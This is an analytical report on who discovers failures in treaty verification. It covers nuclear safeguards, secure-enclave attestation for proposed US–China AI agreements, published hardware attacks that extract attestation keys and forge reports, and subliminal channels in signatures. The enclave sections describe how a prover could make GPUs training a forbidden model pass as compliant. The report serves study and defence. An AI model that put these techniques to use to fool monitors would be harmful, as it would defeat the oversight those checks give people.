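# Who Discovers Verification Failures: Academic Researchers, Defectors and Intelligence Services

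## What is a verification failure, and who is in a position to find one?

Verification means checking that a party to an agreement does what it has promised. The party being checked is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. In a treaty between rivals, each state usually has both roles. Most experience with verification comes from nuclear arms control, where states have used inspectors, satellites and seismic sensors for more than fifty years. Researchers now ask whether similar methods could verify compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence.

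Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that when verification is weak, a state that expects to escape detection tends to have less reason to comply. It also has a reason to cheat early, since its rival may already be cheating. If it does cheat, other states are less likely to stop it in time. In a footnote, Baker assumes that experts scrutinise high-stakes verification systems so closely that a weak system will probably look weak to everyone. That assumption may fail if the prover's engineers have secretly learned to fool a device that the verifier trusts. The verifier would stay confident, the prover would have little to fear, and nothing would change in public view. Much would then depend on who else might find the weakness and whether they would tell anyone.

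### Sealed uranium and chips that report on themselves

Almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Each must declare the amount and location of all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency concentrates on uranium and plutonium because, as Baker explains, obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both metals are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

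Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material against the state's accounts and check the layout of the buildings. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. A seal is a closure, such as a wire loop through a container's lid, that should be impossible to open and reclose without leaving a mark. A camera records who came near the container. If the seal is intact and the pictures show nothing odd, the inspectors can conclude that last year's material is still inside without measuring all of it again.

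This covers only what the state has declared. To find secret plants, the IAEA relies on its own limited information and whatever tips national intelligence agencies choose to give it. It can then investigate a suspect site, which is politically much easier in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the inspectors' rights.

An AI agreement would need a different method of verification. Baker gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model's offensive cyber capabilities reach a certain level. Inspectors walking through a data centre would see identical machines and learn very little about what they were computing, and no state would happily let them read the files. Harack (2026) adds in *AI Verification* that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both parties can examine a computer program in full and check that it will pass on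 only the agreed result. Many proposals therefore rely on the chips themselves for verification.

The relevant component is the secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. Companies use enclaves to run confidential work on computers they don't own. The industry calls this confidential computing, and Harack notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell AI chips support it.

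The useful feature for a verifier is attestation, a chip's signed statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running. In outline, the manufacturer places a secret cryptographic key inside each chip and issues a matching certificate. When the chip loads a program, it computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with the key. The verifier, who can work remotely, uses the certificate to check that a genuine chip produced the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the program both sides approved. If the two match, the chip loaded the approved program.

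All of this depends on the key staying secret. Anyone who extracts it can use an ordinary computer to sign any fingerprint. The prover keeps the chips in his own buildings and can take as long as he wants over a physical attack, such as reading the traffic between processor and memory. Like the seal on the uranium drum, attestation covers only what has been declared, so it gives the verifier no information about undeclared chips. Baker therefore expects that inspectors would still have to visit data centres to confirm that the verification mechanisms are present and intact.

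Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has run a demonstration with the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected code together, then ran it on private data from several organisations. Because they all wanted the exercise to succeed, it is better evidence that the method protects privacy than that it resists cheating. If the United States or China tried hard to break current implementations, Harack writes, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them."

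One remedy he describes has two stages. The prover's hardware would first issue a cryptographic commitment for its computations, which fixes the data without revealing them. Later the prover would bring the data to a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee. There the commitments would expose any substitution, and the verifier could run its tests without seeing the data or revealing the tests to the prover. This would move the most delicate checking off the prover's premises, but the hardware that issues the commitments would remain there, and the verifier would still need a reason to trust it.

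### Mechanism flaws and violations

People use "verification failure" for two different things. One is a mechanism flaw, a weakness in a verification device or protocol that would let a prover cheat undetected. A seal that a skilled technician can reopen without trace has a mechanism flaw even if nobody has ever exploited it. The other is a violation, an actual breach of the agreement, whether or not a mechanism flaw made it possible. A state that takes plutonium out of a declared store for a bomb commits a violation even if the inspectors notice within the week.

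A flaw in a verification system and a violation can each occur without the other. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from commercial enclaves with cheap equipment, but no arms agreement relied on those chips, so there was no violation. Violations can also occur when the system works and the verifier catches them. Baker counts a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear verification systems, including the development of a banned type of missile, and reports that the systems detected every one. A violation may also occur where no verification mechanism exists. The Soviet biological weapons programme broke a convention that did not provide for routine inspections.

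Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 combined the two. The protocol was flawed because the IAEA's system at that time concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and Iraq, in Baker's words, "nearly developed nuclear weapons in spite of inspections". The same system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although Baker adds that each of the weapons programmes behind them became known or ended before it produced a weapon. Governments responded to the Iraqi case by greatly strengthening inspectors' powers.

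The nuclear test bans come closest to an example of neither a violation nor a verification failure. Baker finds no clear violation of these treaties, and no known major failure of the international network of about 300 sensor stations that monitors for explosions. But from outside, an undetected violation looks just like compliance, and a device with an unreported flaw looks like a sound one. A verifier can identify cases of the other three combinations with some confidence after the event, but a finding of "neither" is always provisional.

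### Who looks, and whom they tell

Academic researchers have mostly found mechanism flaws, while defectors and spies have mostly found violations. These are different kinds of discovery, so counting them doesn't show which group is better at finding failures. Researchers who publish a paper on a broken enclave show that cheating was possible on a machine in their own laboratory, but not that any state ever cheated that way. A defector's account of a secret weapons plant, if true, establishes that a state did cheat, though often no verification device was involved. Researchers can also attack a chip years before any treaty depends on it, whereas nobody can report a violation until a state has made a commitment.

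Finders also differ in what they do with a discovery. Academics who break a commercial chip usually follow coordinated disclosure, reporting the flaw to the manufacturer first and publishing it after an agreed delay. Manufacturers have their own red teams, which are authorized to attack a system to find its flaws and can consult design files that outsiders never see. Government laboratories study the devices their own state relies on, and sometimes those a rival relies on, and they may classify what they learn.

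Inspectors are entitled by an agreement to enter sites and take measurements. Intelligence services work without such permission. Treaty-makers call part of their equipment "national technical means", which are a state's own satellites, sensors and interception systems for monitoring others' compliance. Under some of their treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union had only satellites and, Baker presumes, spies to monitor each other.

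A defector, in the intelligence sense rather than the game-theory sense, is an insider who leaves a state's service and tells a foreign government what they know. A dissident or whistleblower is an insider or citizen who reports wrongdoing to the public or an authorised body without entering another state's service. Both may know the same facts, but a defector usually tells an intelligence service first, and that service can keep the information secret for years.

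| Finder | Needs access to | Mostly finds | Normally tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | A device they can buy, rent or borrow; laboratory equipment; technical documents | Mechanism flaws | The manufacturer, then the public |
| Manufacturers' own teams | Designs, source code, prototypes | Mechanism flaws | Colleagues who can repair the flaw; often customers, once a repair exists |
| Government laboratories | The device, sometimes its designs; classified knowledge of attacks | Mechanism flaws | Their own government |
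| Inspectors | Sites, records and materials that the agreement opens to them | Violations, and signs of tampering | The body that sent them, which informs governments |
| Intelligence services | Satellite images, intercepted messages, recruited agents | Violations | Their own government; allies and inspectors when it suits them |
| Defectors | Their own former work inside a programme | Violations | The government that receives them |
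| Dissidents and whistleblowers | Their workplace, colleagues or neighbourhood | Violations | The press, the public or an authorised body |

The categories overlap in practice. An inspector may notice that a seal is easy to forge, and an engineer at a chip firm may become a whistleblower. Academics and dissidents are the only finders in the table who regularly set out to inform the public. For most of the others, an employer or a host government decides whether anyone else learns what they found. An intelligence service that knows of a secret plant may tip off the IAEA or stay silent to protect its source.

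A prover's own government laboratory is the hardest finder to account for. If its staff discover how to forge a chip's attestation, the discovery won't appear in academic papers or, at first, in defectors' testimony. Outsiders would learn of it only if an insider talked, someone caught the state using it, or a second party independently found the same flaw, which is called rediscovery.

### The state of US–China talks on AI

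As of the latest reports, which came before the two presidents' December 2026 meeting in Miami, the United States and China had no AI agreement with verification provisions in force. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces their talks to the Beijing summit of May 2026, which China's government said had produced a formal dialogue, though Washington had yet to issue a parallel statement. The White House announced a dialogue in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that this "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, would meet by November.

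The two sides also agreed in September to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel has any verification or enforcement mechanism, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026). It described both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other, like the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. The alert channel was not yet operational by mid-November, according to VOA (2026), which cited Reuters. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

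The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer communication on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention how either side would check the other. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would be or how they would apply.

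Bessent then described a more specific understanding, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Such a promise would be hard to verify in any case, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

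Fuller schemes exist as proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. They made verification a key part of the agreement because the parties would not trust one another. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discussed approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautioned that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

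There is therefore no record of cheating under an AI agreement, detected or missed, to show who would find it, so any answer must be projected from nuclear and biological arms control and from computer security. Baker defends the nuclear comparison by saying that both kinds of treaty must restrict governments and companies, protect secrets and withstand well-resourced adversaries. He argues that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI rules through hardware would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. But he concedes that states are probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. The materials also differ, since plutonium emits radiation whatever its owner intends to do with it, while a chip training a forbidden model gives off much the same heat as one training a permitted model.

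## Why do academic researchers find so many flaws in secure enclaves?

In four weeks of autumn 2025, university teams published three physical attacks on the secure enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. The most expensive required about $1,000 of equipment. Academics find so many flaws largely because these enclaves come in ordinary commercial chips. Researchers can buy one, attack it at little legal risk and build careers on the resulting paper. Manufacturers' own staff also find many flaws but publish much less about them, so the public record overstates the academics' share.

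### Three attacks on the memory bus

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. Everything the processor writes to memory or reads from it crosses this connection, called the memory bus. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it across, so the interposer should pick up only unreadable data.

WireTap, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, passively intercepted data from SGX (Software Guard Extensions), an Intel enclave technology, on servers with older DDR4 memory. The equipment cost about $1,000. According to Intel, the researchers matched encrypted values with the originals to build a dictionary, which an attacker could use to try to recover the keys that sign attestations.

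Researchers from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham tampered with the traffic as well. Their attack, Battering RAM, also worked on DDR4. The interposer made two addresses point to the same physical location in memory, so an attacker could read and rewrite an SGX enclave's data through an address that the processor treated as harmless. The same device defeated AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines (software-simulated computers that can share a server). *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) explains that the attacker can get past SEV-SNP's attestation check by replaying the state of another protected machine.

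Researchers at KU Leuven said the Battering RAM attack costs less than €50 and that anyone with limited access to a server's motherboard could carry it out without leaving a trace. The same group had broken AMD's protections the year before with equipment that cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. The manufacturers fixed that flaw in software, but Battering RAM bypassed the fix.

*TEE.fail*, published on 28 October by much the same team as WireTap, extended the listening method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe building the device for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. That figure goes back to a 2020 attack by Lee, Jung and colleagues, described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, which revealed which addresses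 an enclave used but not what it stored there.

TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They also extracted signing keys belonging to software running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server chips.

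### How equal data give a key away

None of these teams broke the cipher. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a design choice called deterministic memory encryption. The processor mixes the memory address into the encryption, so the same number looks different at different addresses, but at any one address it always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. Someone watching the bus can therefore tell when a value comes back, even though they can't decode it directly.

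Watching encrypted data would reveal little about many programs, but signing software is more exposed because it processes a secret number a few binary digits at a time. For each group of digits, it fetches one entry from a small table it prepared in advance. An observer who has learned what each entry looks like when encrypted can see which one the program fetched and work out the digits. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key by watching a single signing operation.

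Careful programmers write software that handles secrets so that it takes the same time whatever the secret is, which keeps an attacker from working out the secret by timing the software. The Hacker News reported that the AMD target in TEE.fail had this protection, along with a newer AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the software running the server. Neither helped against an attacker monitoring the memory bus.

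Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had a stronger design that varied the encryption on every write, so a repeated value looked different each time. Servers need far more protected memory, and Chuang and colleagues describe the weaker scheme as a step back that Intel took to go from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The encryption engine is part of the processor's circuitry, and Intel has indicated that no update to the processor's internal code can change it. Software can disguise the repetition, probably with considerable overhead, but otherwise a repair has to wait for new chips.

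A stolen attestation key is worth more than the data on any one machine. A verifier checks an Intel attestation by following a chain of signatures. Intel certifies a key belonging to the chip, the chip's key signs a second key, and the second key signs the report. Chuang and colleagues stole the chip's key and used it to sign their own second keys. Reports signed with those keys would pass verification even with no enclave running, because Intel had certified the chip's key.

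The forgery extends to Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), which do most of the computing for AI. These chips sign their own attestations, but the check on the whole system relies on the main processor's protected virtual machine. After forging that machine's attestation, the team presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it were theirs, and ran AI workloads without protection while passing the check. A prover could use the same method to pass off attestations from a few compliant GPUs as coming from others that were training a forbidden model.

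The damage to AMD was narrower. *2cVM* points out that AMD's chips sign attestations in a separate security processor, so a listener on the memory bus doesn't obtain the attestation key. The next two attacks, about six months later, showed that AMD's attestation wasn't safe.

### Whose guards are watching the server?

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks that their products should withstand. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that it had explained this limit in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the catalogue number that the industry uses to track publicly known flaws, and it advised customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust. Intel repeated that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its statement on the third attack. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus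 Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are outside its threat model.

This answer is tolerable for most cloud customers. A large provider's data centre has guards and locked cages, so *TEE Anchor* rates machines there as more resistant. The provider would also risk its business by attacking its customers. Schneier, however, writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." He has a point, since enclaves are meant to keep out the provider, which has physical access to the machines.

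Treaty verifiers have no such choice about their threat model, because the prover keeps the chips in its own buildings and employs the guards. Good physical security makes matters worse, because it keeps out the people who might notice tampering.

The usual advice after TEE.fail is also much less useful in a treaty. Chuang and colleagues report that some projects have begun to accept attestations only from machines in a secure cloud, or only from listed chips in places known to be safe. These measures rely on trusting the owner of the place, but in a treaty the owner is the party the verifier is checking. A list of chips would still help somewhat, since a key stolen from an unlisted machine would be worthless and inspectors would know which machines to examine. To cheat, the prover would have to tamper with a listed machine between visits.

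### The attacks of 2026

Two of the attacks published in 2026 needed no work on the hardware. The first, Fabricked, came from ETH Zurich in April. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how it exploits an AMD server's startup. The motherboard's built-in software, which AMD's design treats as untrusted, is supposed to lock the settings that direct memory traffic, but a malicious version skips that step.

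The attacker can then divert the security processor's messages while that processor sets up the table that records who may use which part of memory. The table never gets filled in, yet the system reports that protection is active. The researchers could read the memory of protected machines and forge attestation reports, with a 100 per cent success rate. AMD accepted this one as a flaw, gave it a CVE and issued patches for three generations of processor.

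The second attack went deeper but applied to older chips. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), Shen and Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. Each chip contains a secret seed and derives its attestation keys by repeatedly applying a one-way calculation to it. Newer firmware receives a value from earlier in the sequence. Anyone with that value can calculate the keys of older versions, but nobody can work backwards from an old key to a newer one. A chip running outdated, broken firmware should therefore be unable to pass as an updated one.

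Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the security processor with old firmware. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses holding the chip's secrets against reading, but not properly against writing. This allowed them to recover the seed and derive the key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has yet to release. A verifier would therefore learn nothing from such a chip's report, even if it perfectly showed fully updated firmware.

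In September a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published DDRop, another physical attack, which blocks selected writes to memory. The processor then reads back the old contents and accepts them, because the encryption keeps data secret but doesn't ensure that they are recent. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts for each device, excluding labour and research costs. Earlier listening devices had to slow down DDR5 memory, which someone might notice. The DDRop device runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes and do the rest in software.

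On TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), Intel's technology for protecting virtual machines, the team used vanished writes to take over the tables that control access to memory. They could then start their own virtual machine, overwrite the record of what it had loaded, and request an attestation. Without the team having to steal a key, Intel's firmware signed a valid report in which the rogue machine appeared to be running trusted software.

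After Battering RAM, Intel had pointed customers to a stronger setting, cryptographic integrity, as additional protection against attacks that manipulate addresses. TDX also offers such a mode, though it isn't the default. It would stop an attacker using DDRop from switching someone else's virtual machine into debug mode and copying its memory, but not from forging the attestation of a machine he runs himself. A cloud customer may care more about the copying, but an arms-control verifier should worry about the forgery, since a prover would be attesting to its own machines.

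DDRop is the first attack to actively tamper with DDR5 memory and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to its developers in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). It had a more limited effect on AMD's chips. Intel and AMD accepted the findings but said they fell outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and no simple software patch is possible.

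Other researchers have studied what surrounds the chip. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. The protocol checks which software is running but not where, so an attacker can let the client verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. *TDXRay* (2026), a study of Intel's TDX, examines side channels, which are clues such as patterns of memory use that a server's owner can observe from outside the enclave. Most deployments exclude side channels from their threat models too.

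### When several teams find the same flaw

WireTap and Battering RAM appeared within days of each other. According to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*, the American and European teams worked independently and arrived at very similar methods. This was not quite rediscovery in the strict sense, since one device only eavesdropped on data while the other tampered with it, but both exploited the same weakness in the encryption.

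Two famous cases from 2018 fit the definition better. Meltdown, made public that January, allowed an ordinary program to read memory that belonged to the operating system. Three groups had reported it independently, only one of them a university: a researcher at Google's Project Zero, the German security firm Cyberus Technology, and Graz University of Technology.

Foreshadow followed in August. It used a related weakness to read the contents of SGX enclaves, including attestation keys, using only software. A team at KU Leuven reported the flaw to Intel on 3 January 2018. A second team reported the same flaw on 23 January, while the first report was still secret. Its members worked at the Technion in Israel, the universities of Michigan and Adelaide, and Data61, an Australian research agency.

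A flaw in an enclave may stay secret for as little as twenty days, because teams in this field read the same papers and buy the same chips. Once somebody publishes a new way of thinking about processors, several groups tend to try it on the next obvious target. A state that was hiding an enclave attack would therefore have to consider that a doctoral student elsewhere could have the same idea, even if its own engineers kept quiet.

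The history of Meltdown is less reassuring for a verifier. The Graz researchers reproduced the flaw on Intel processors released as early as 2011, years before three groups reported it within months of one another. A government laboratory that found it in 2012 might have been able to exploit it for five years. The public record also would not show a fourth finder who chose not to report it. These cases show that rediscovery can be fast once a line of research is fashionable, but estimating a typical rate requires studies of large collections of flaws, including those found only once.

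### Why these chips are easy to study

Every attack in this record began with someone obtaining a chip. Shen and Qin used a standard AMD processor in a commercially available motherboard. Chuang and colleagues bought their measuring equipment cheaply second-hand, because it was outdated and not intended for such work. None of the researchers needed the manufacturer's permission, and a laboratory that ruins a processor can order another. Outsiders could not scrutinize a verification device in this way if they were unable to buy one.

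Published documentation also helps, mostly by giving researchers a precise claim to disprove. AMD promises in its white paper on SEV-SNP that an attacker can't benefit from returning a chip to older firmware, and Shen and Qin set out to test that. AMD publishes nothing about how the chip guards its seed, so the two researchers worked that out by reverse engineering (taking a finished product apart to reconstruct its design), which made their work slower.

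Researchers also learn from one another's attacks. DDRop published its circuit diagrams, board files and firmware, and TEE.fail published schematics of its interposer. Other researchers can use these to check the results and start from a working design. A prover's engineers can use them too, and may do so to defeat verification.

Academics also have career reasons to look for these flaws. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM along with forthcoming presentations at Black Hat Europe, an industry conference, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which is among the most prestigious venues in the field. Fabricked went to USENIX Security and DDRop to the ACM's main security conference. Papers at such conferences help doctoral students get jobs and professors get grants. The university's research fund and public funds in Flanders paid for Battering RAM, and none of them has a stake in Intel's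 reputation. But a group that spends a year failing to break a chip has much less to publish, so nobody can tell from the published attacks how many attempts a well-made enclave survives.

These researchers are mostly safe from prosecution. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking statute for good-faith security research. Manufacturers have also become more receptive. Intel publishes an address and an encryption key for reporting flaws, and both Intel and AMD thanked the TEE.fail team by name, though they declined to fix the flaws it had found. Researchers run little risk when they break a product they own, in their own laboratory, and the company wants to hear about it. Attacking a treaty device in a rival's data centre would look much more like espionage.

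In return for this tolerance, researchers accept coordinated disclosure and its delays, which vary widely. CyberInsider reports that researchers notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia about TEE.fail between April and August 2025.

| Attack | Manufacturers informed | Made public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 3 January 2018 | 14 August 2018 | About seven months |
| TEE.fail | April to August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Two to six months, depending on the company |
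| Fabricked | August 2025 | April 2026 | About eight months |
| Shen and Qin, running code on the security processor | 6 January 2026 | May 2026 | About four months |
| Shen and Qin, extracting the seed | 8 April 2026 | May 2026 | About one month |

Between the time a flaw is reported to the manufacturer and the time it is made public, the finders and the manufacturer know about it but customers don't. A treaty verifier would be in the same position as customers unless the agreement gave it a right to early notice. An agreement between the United States and China would face a further difficulty because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. Under current disclosure practice, an American company would be told first about a flaw in devices both countries relied on, and China would have reason to wonder who else had been told.

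Shen and Qin's conduct is mildly encouraging on this point. The two researchers, who work at a Chinese state academy, found a way to forge attestations from chips made by AMD, an American company. They told AMD and, at its request, waited until May to publish. But AMD had since replaced that processor generation twice, and as far as anyone knows, no government had a strategic interest in keeping the flaw secret.

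### What manufacturers find themselves

Intel's figures imply that academics found only a minority of the vulnerabilities it published in 2019 and 2020. Its product security reports credit Intel employees with 144 of the 236 published in 2019 (61 per cent) and 109 of the 231 published in 2020 (47 per cent). Most of the rest came through the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and many people who collect bounties are independent researchers or employees of security firms.

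These totals cover everything Intel sells, including graphics drivers and network software, and a minor driver bug counts as much as the loss of an attestation key. They also include only flaws that received a CVE. Intel decided not to issue one for WireTap or Battering RAM, so a count of this kind leaves out such attacks, however serious they would be for a verifier. The figures therefore can't show who finds most of the ways to defeat an enclave when the machine's owner is the attacker. Almost all the published work on those attacks comes from universities, sometimes with colleagues from industry. Google contributed to DDRop, and the memory manufacturer SK Hynix contributed to the 2020 attack.

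Counting flaws by who found them often makes the division of labour between academics and manufacturers look clearer than it is. After the two academic teams reported Foreshadow, Intel's engineers, who had access to the designs, examined the cause and found two related variants, which threatened operating systems and virtual machines as well as enclaves.

AMD's bulletins credit outside finders case by case, but don't give the share of flaws found by its own staff. They are also terse. Shen and Qin searched old bulletins for a flaw they could use and complained that most entries lacked usable technical detail. A 2021 bulletin briefly acknowledged a flaw in how Milan chips decrypt their firmware, but outsiders could not tell from it whether anyone could exploit the flaw in practice. A verifier reading it that year would have had no particular reason to stop trusting the chip's attestations.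 Five years later, Shen and Qin used the flaw as the first step towards obtaining the seed.

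## Who found the flaws in protocols and seals designed for verification?

A few tools were designed for verification, unlike secure enclaves, which chipmakers designed for cloud customers. The flaws in these tools are therefore a closer guide to what could go wrong under an AI agreement. Staff at American weapons laboratories found the best-known flaws in tools meant for nuclear treaties. Academics found the flaws in protocols that anyone could read, in one case within five months and in another after 17 years.

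### Counting missiles without locating them

Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a protocol to show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* outlines the plan, which the press called the missile shell game. Giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random among the silos, and observers could not tell whether a truck was loaded. To be sure of hitting the missiles, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy all 1,000 silos, which planners thought impractical.

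Moscow would want proof that there were only 100 missiles, so each silo would contain a Soviet sensor package. The package would detect whether a missile was there, sign a yes or a no, and send the answer to Moscow through an American monitoring station. The signature would show Moscow that the Americans hadn't forged the answer. The Americans could read every message before passing it on, and only they would know which sensor was in which silo. If Moscow counted more than 100 yeses, it would have caught the Americans cheating.

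The defence contractor TRW developed the system with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking service, according to ScienceBlogs (2018). The experts involved had already approved it when it reached Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory that was to help with the hardware. The cryptography wasn't Sandia's job, but Gustavus Simmons, who worked there and knew the subject well, noticed that a signing module built by the Soviets could hide extra information in its signatures. He later named such hidden paths subliminal channels.

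### How ten hidden bits find a silo

The simplest version carries one bit, a 0 or a 1. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a cipher with two secret encryption keys and one decryption key. The two encryption keys turn the same message into different strings, but both strings decrypt to that message. The sender uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The host country decrypts the string, finds the message it expected and lets it through. The receiver knows both encryption keys, so he encrypts the message with each to see which one the sender used.

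Moscow could learn from one bit which half of the missile field a sensor was in. With ten bits it could identify the exact silo, because ten binary digits have 1,024 combinations and there were only 1,000 silos. If a sensor in silo 613 (1001100101 in binary) could hide only two bits in each message, it could send 10, 01, 10, 01 and 01 in five successive reports.

Moscow would need some way to tell that the five reports came from the same sensor, but it would have to match them only once. The sensor stays in its silo while the missiles move. Once Moscow knew a sensor was in silo 613, every later yes from it would reveal a missile's position. After five rounds of reports from the whole field, Moscow could aim at 100 silos instead of 1,000.

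Later signature schemes left more room. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), an American standard of the 1990s, the signer picks a fresh random number *k* for each signature and computes

*r* = (*g*^*k* mod *p*) mod *q*

where *g*, *p* and *q* are public numbers and "mod" means the remainder after division. The result *r* forms half of the signature and looks random whatever *k* is. A dishonest sensor can try one *k* after another until ten agreed digits of *r* happen to read 1001100101. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, in *The Newton Channel*, put the effort for ten bits at about a thousand tries in a closely related scheme, and every further bit doubles it. The signature is perfectly valid, and the host can't object to it, since an honest sensor might have picked the same *k* by chance.

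Unlike the enclave attacks, which help the prover cheat by forging an attestation, the subliminal channel would have helped the verifier spy. Spying could ruin an agreement just as cheating could, because a state won't allow monitoring equipment on its territory if it expects the equipment to leak its secrets. A state would have the same worry about a rival's device in an AI data centre. Anderson and colleagues point out that even a narrow channel can leak cryptographic keys, which in many systems are at most a few hundred bits long.

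### From a classified discovery to a public field

According to ScienceBlogs, the NSA replied that the method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the shell game, which Simmons attributed to its cost rather than his discovery.

A reader of the blog doubted that the SALT II arms treaty of 1979 limited Minuteman missiles in the way Simmons's story requires, and suspected that he had confused them with a later missile, the MX. Simmons wrote one of his accounts about twenty years after the event, using diagrams based on notes he no longer understood. The exact form of the original attack is therefore uncertain, but the principle is not in doubt, because Simmons and others published worked examples that anyone can check.

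Simmons presented the idea at the Crypto '83 conference in Santa Barbara in August 1983, about five years after the discovery. He set the problem in a prison, where two inmates plan an escape through messages that the warden reads. Secrecy may explain only part of the delay, since the Crypto conferences began in 1981 and there were few places to publish such work before then. In his Eurocrypt paper the following year, Simmons wrote that he had first thought of the channel as a way of cheating in treaty verification. His histories of the missile protocol appeared in the 1990s.

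Once the idea was public, outsiders extended it. Simmons had based one of his 1984 examples on a new signature scheme by three academics, Ong, Schnorr and Shamir. The mathematician J. M. Pollard broke that scheme within a week of the talk, and Simmons had to add a postscript. Simmons had also asked whether a signer could hide a lot of information without giving the recipient the signing key. Anderson and his co-authors, three of them at universities and one in the Finnish Defence Forces, found that one well-known scheme allowed this, though doing so exposed part of the key.

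Critics had claimed that the DSA looked as if someone had designed it to carry as much hidden information as possible, which a senior NSA official denied. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the official was right, because the DSA closed the wide channel they had just discovered.

Sandia worked on repairs and published them. Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* belongs to a series of papers about a host and a monitor who each assume the other is deceitful. One defense against subliminal channels is a signature scheme with no random choice, such as RSA. Each message then has only one valid signature, so the device can't hide information in its choice of signature.

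*Nuclear Command and Control* describes how this thinking shaped seismic sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban. Engineers put the sensor in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete, so the sensor itself would probably register any tampering. The device generates its signing key only after both sides have sealed it. Otherwise one side could disown an awkward reading by claiming that the official who held the key had defected and forged the data.

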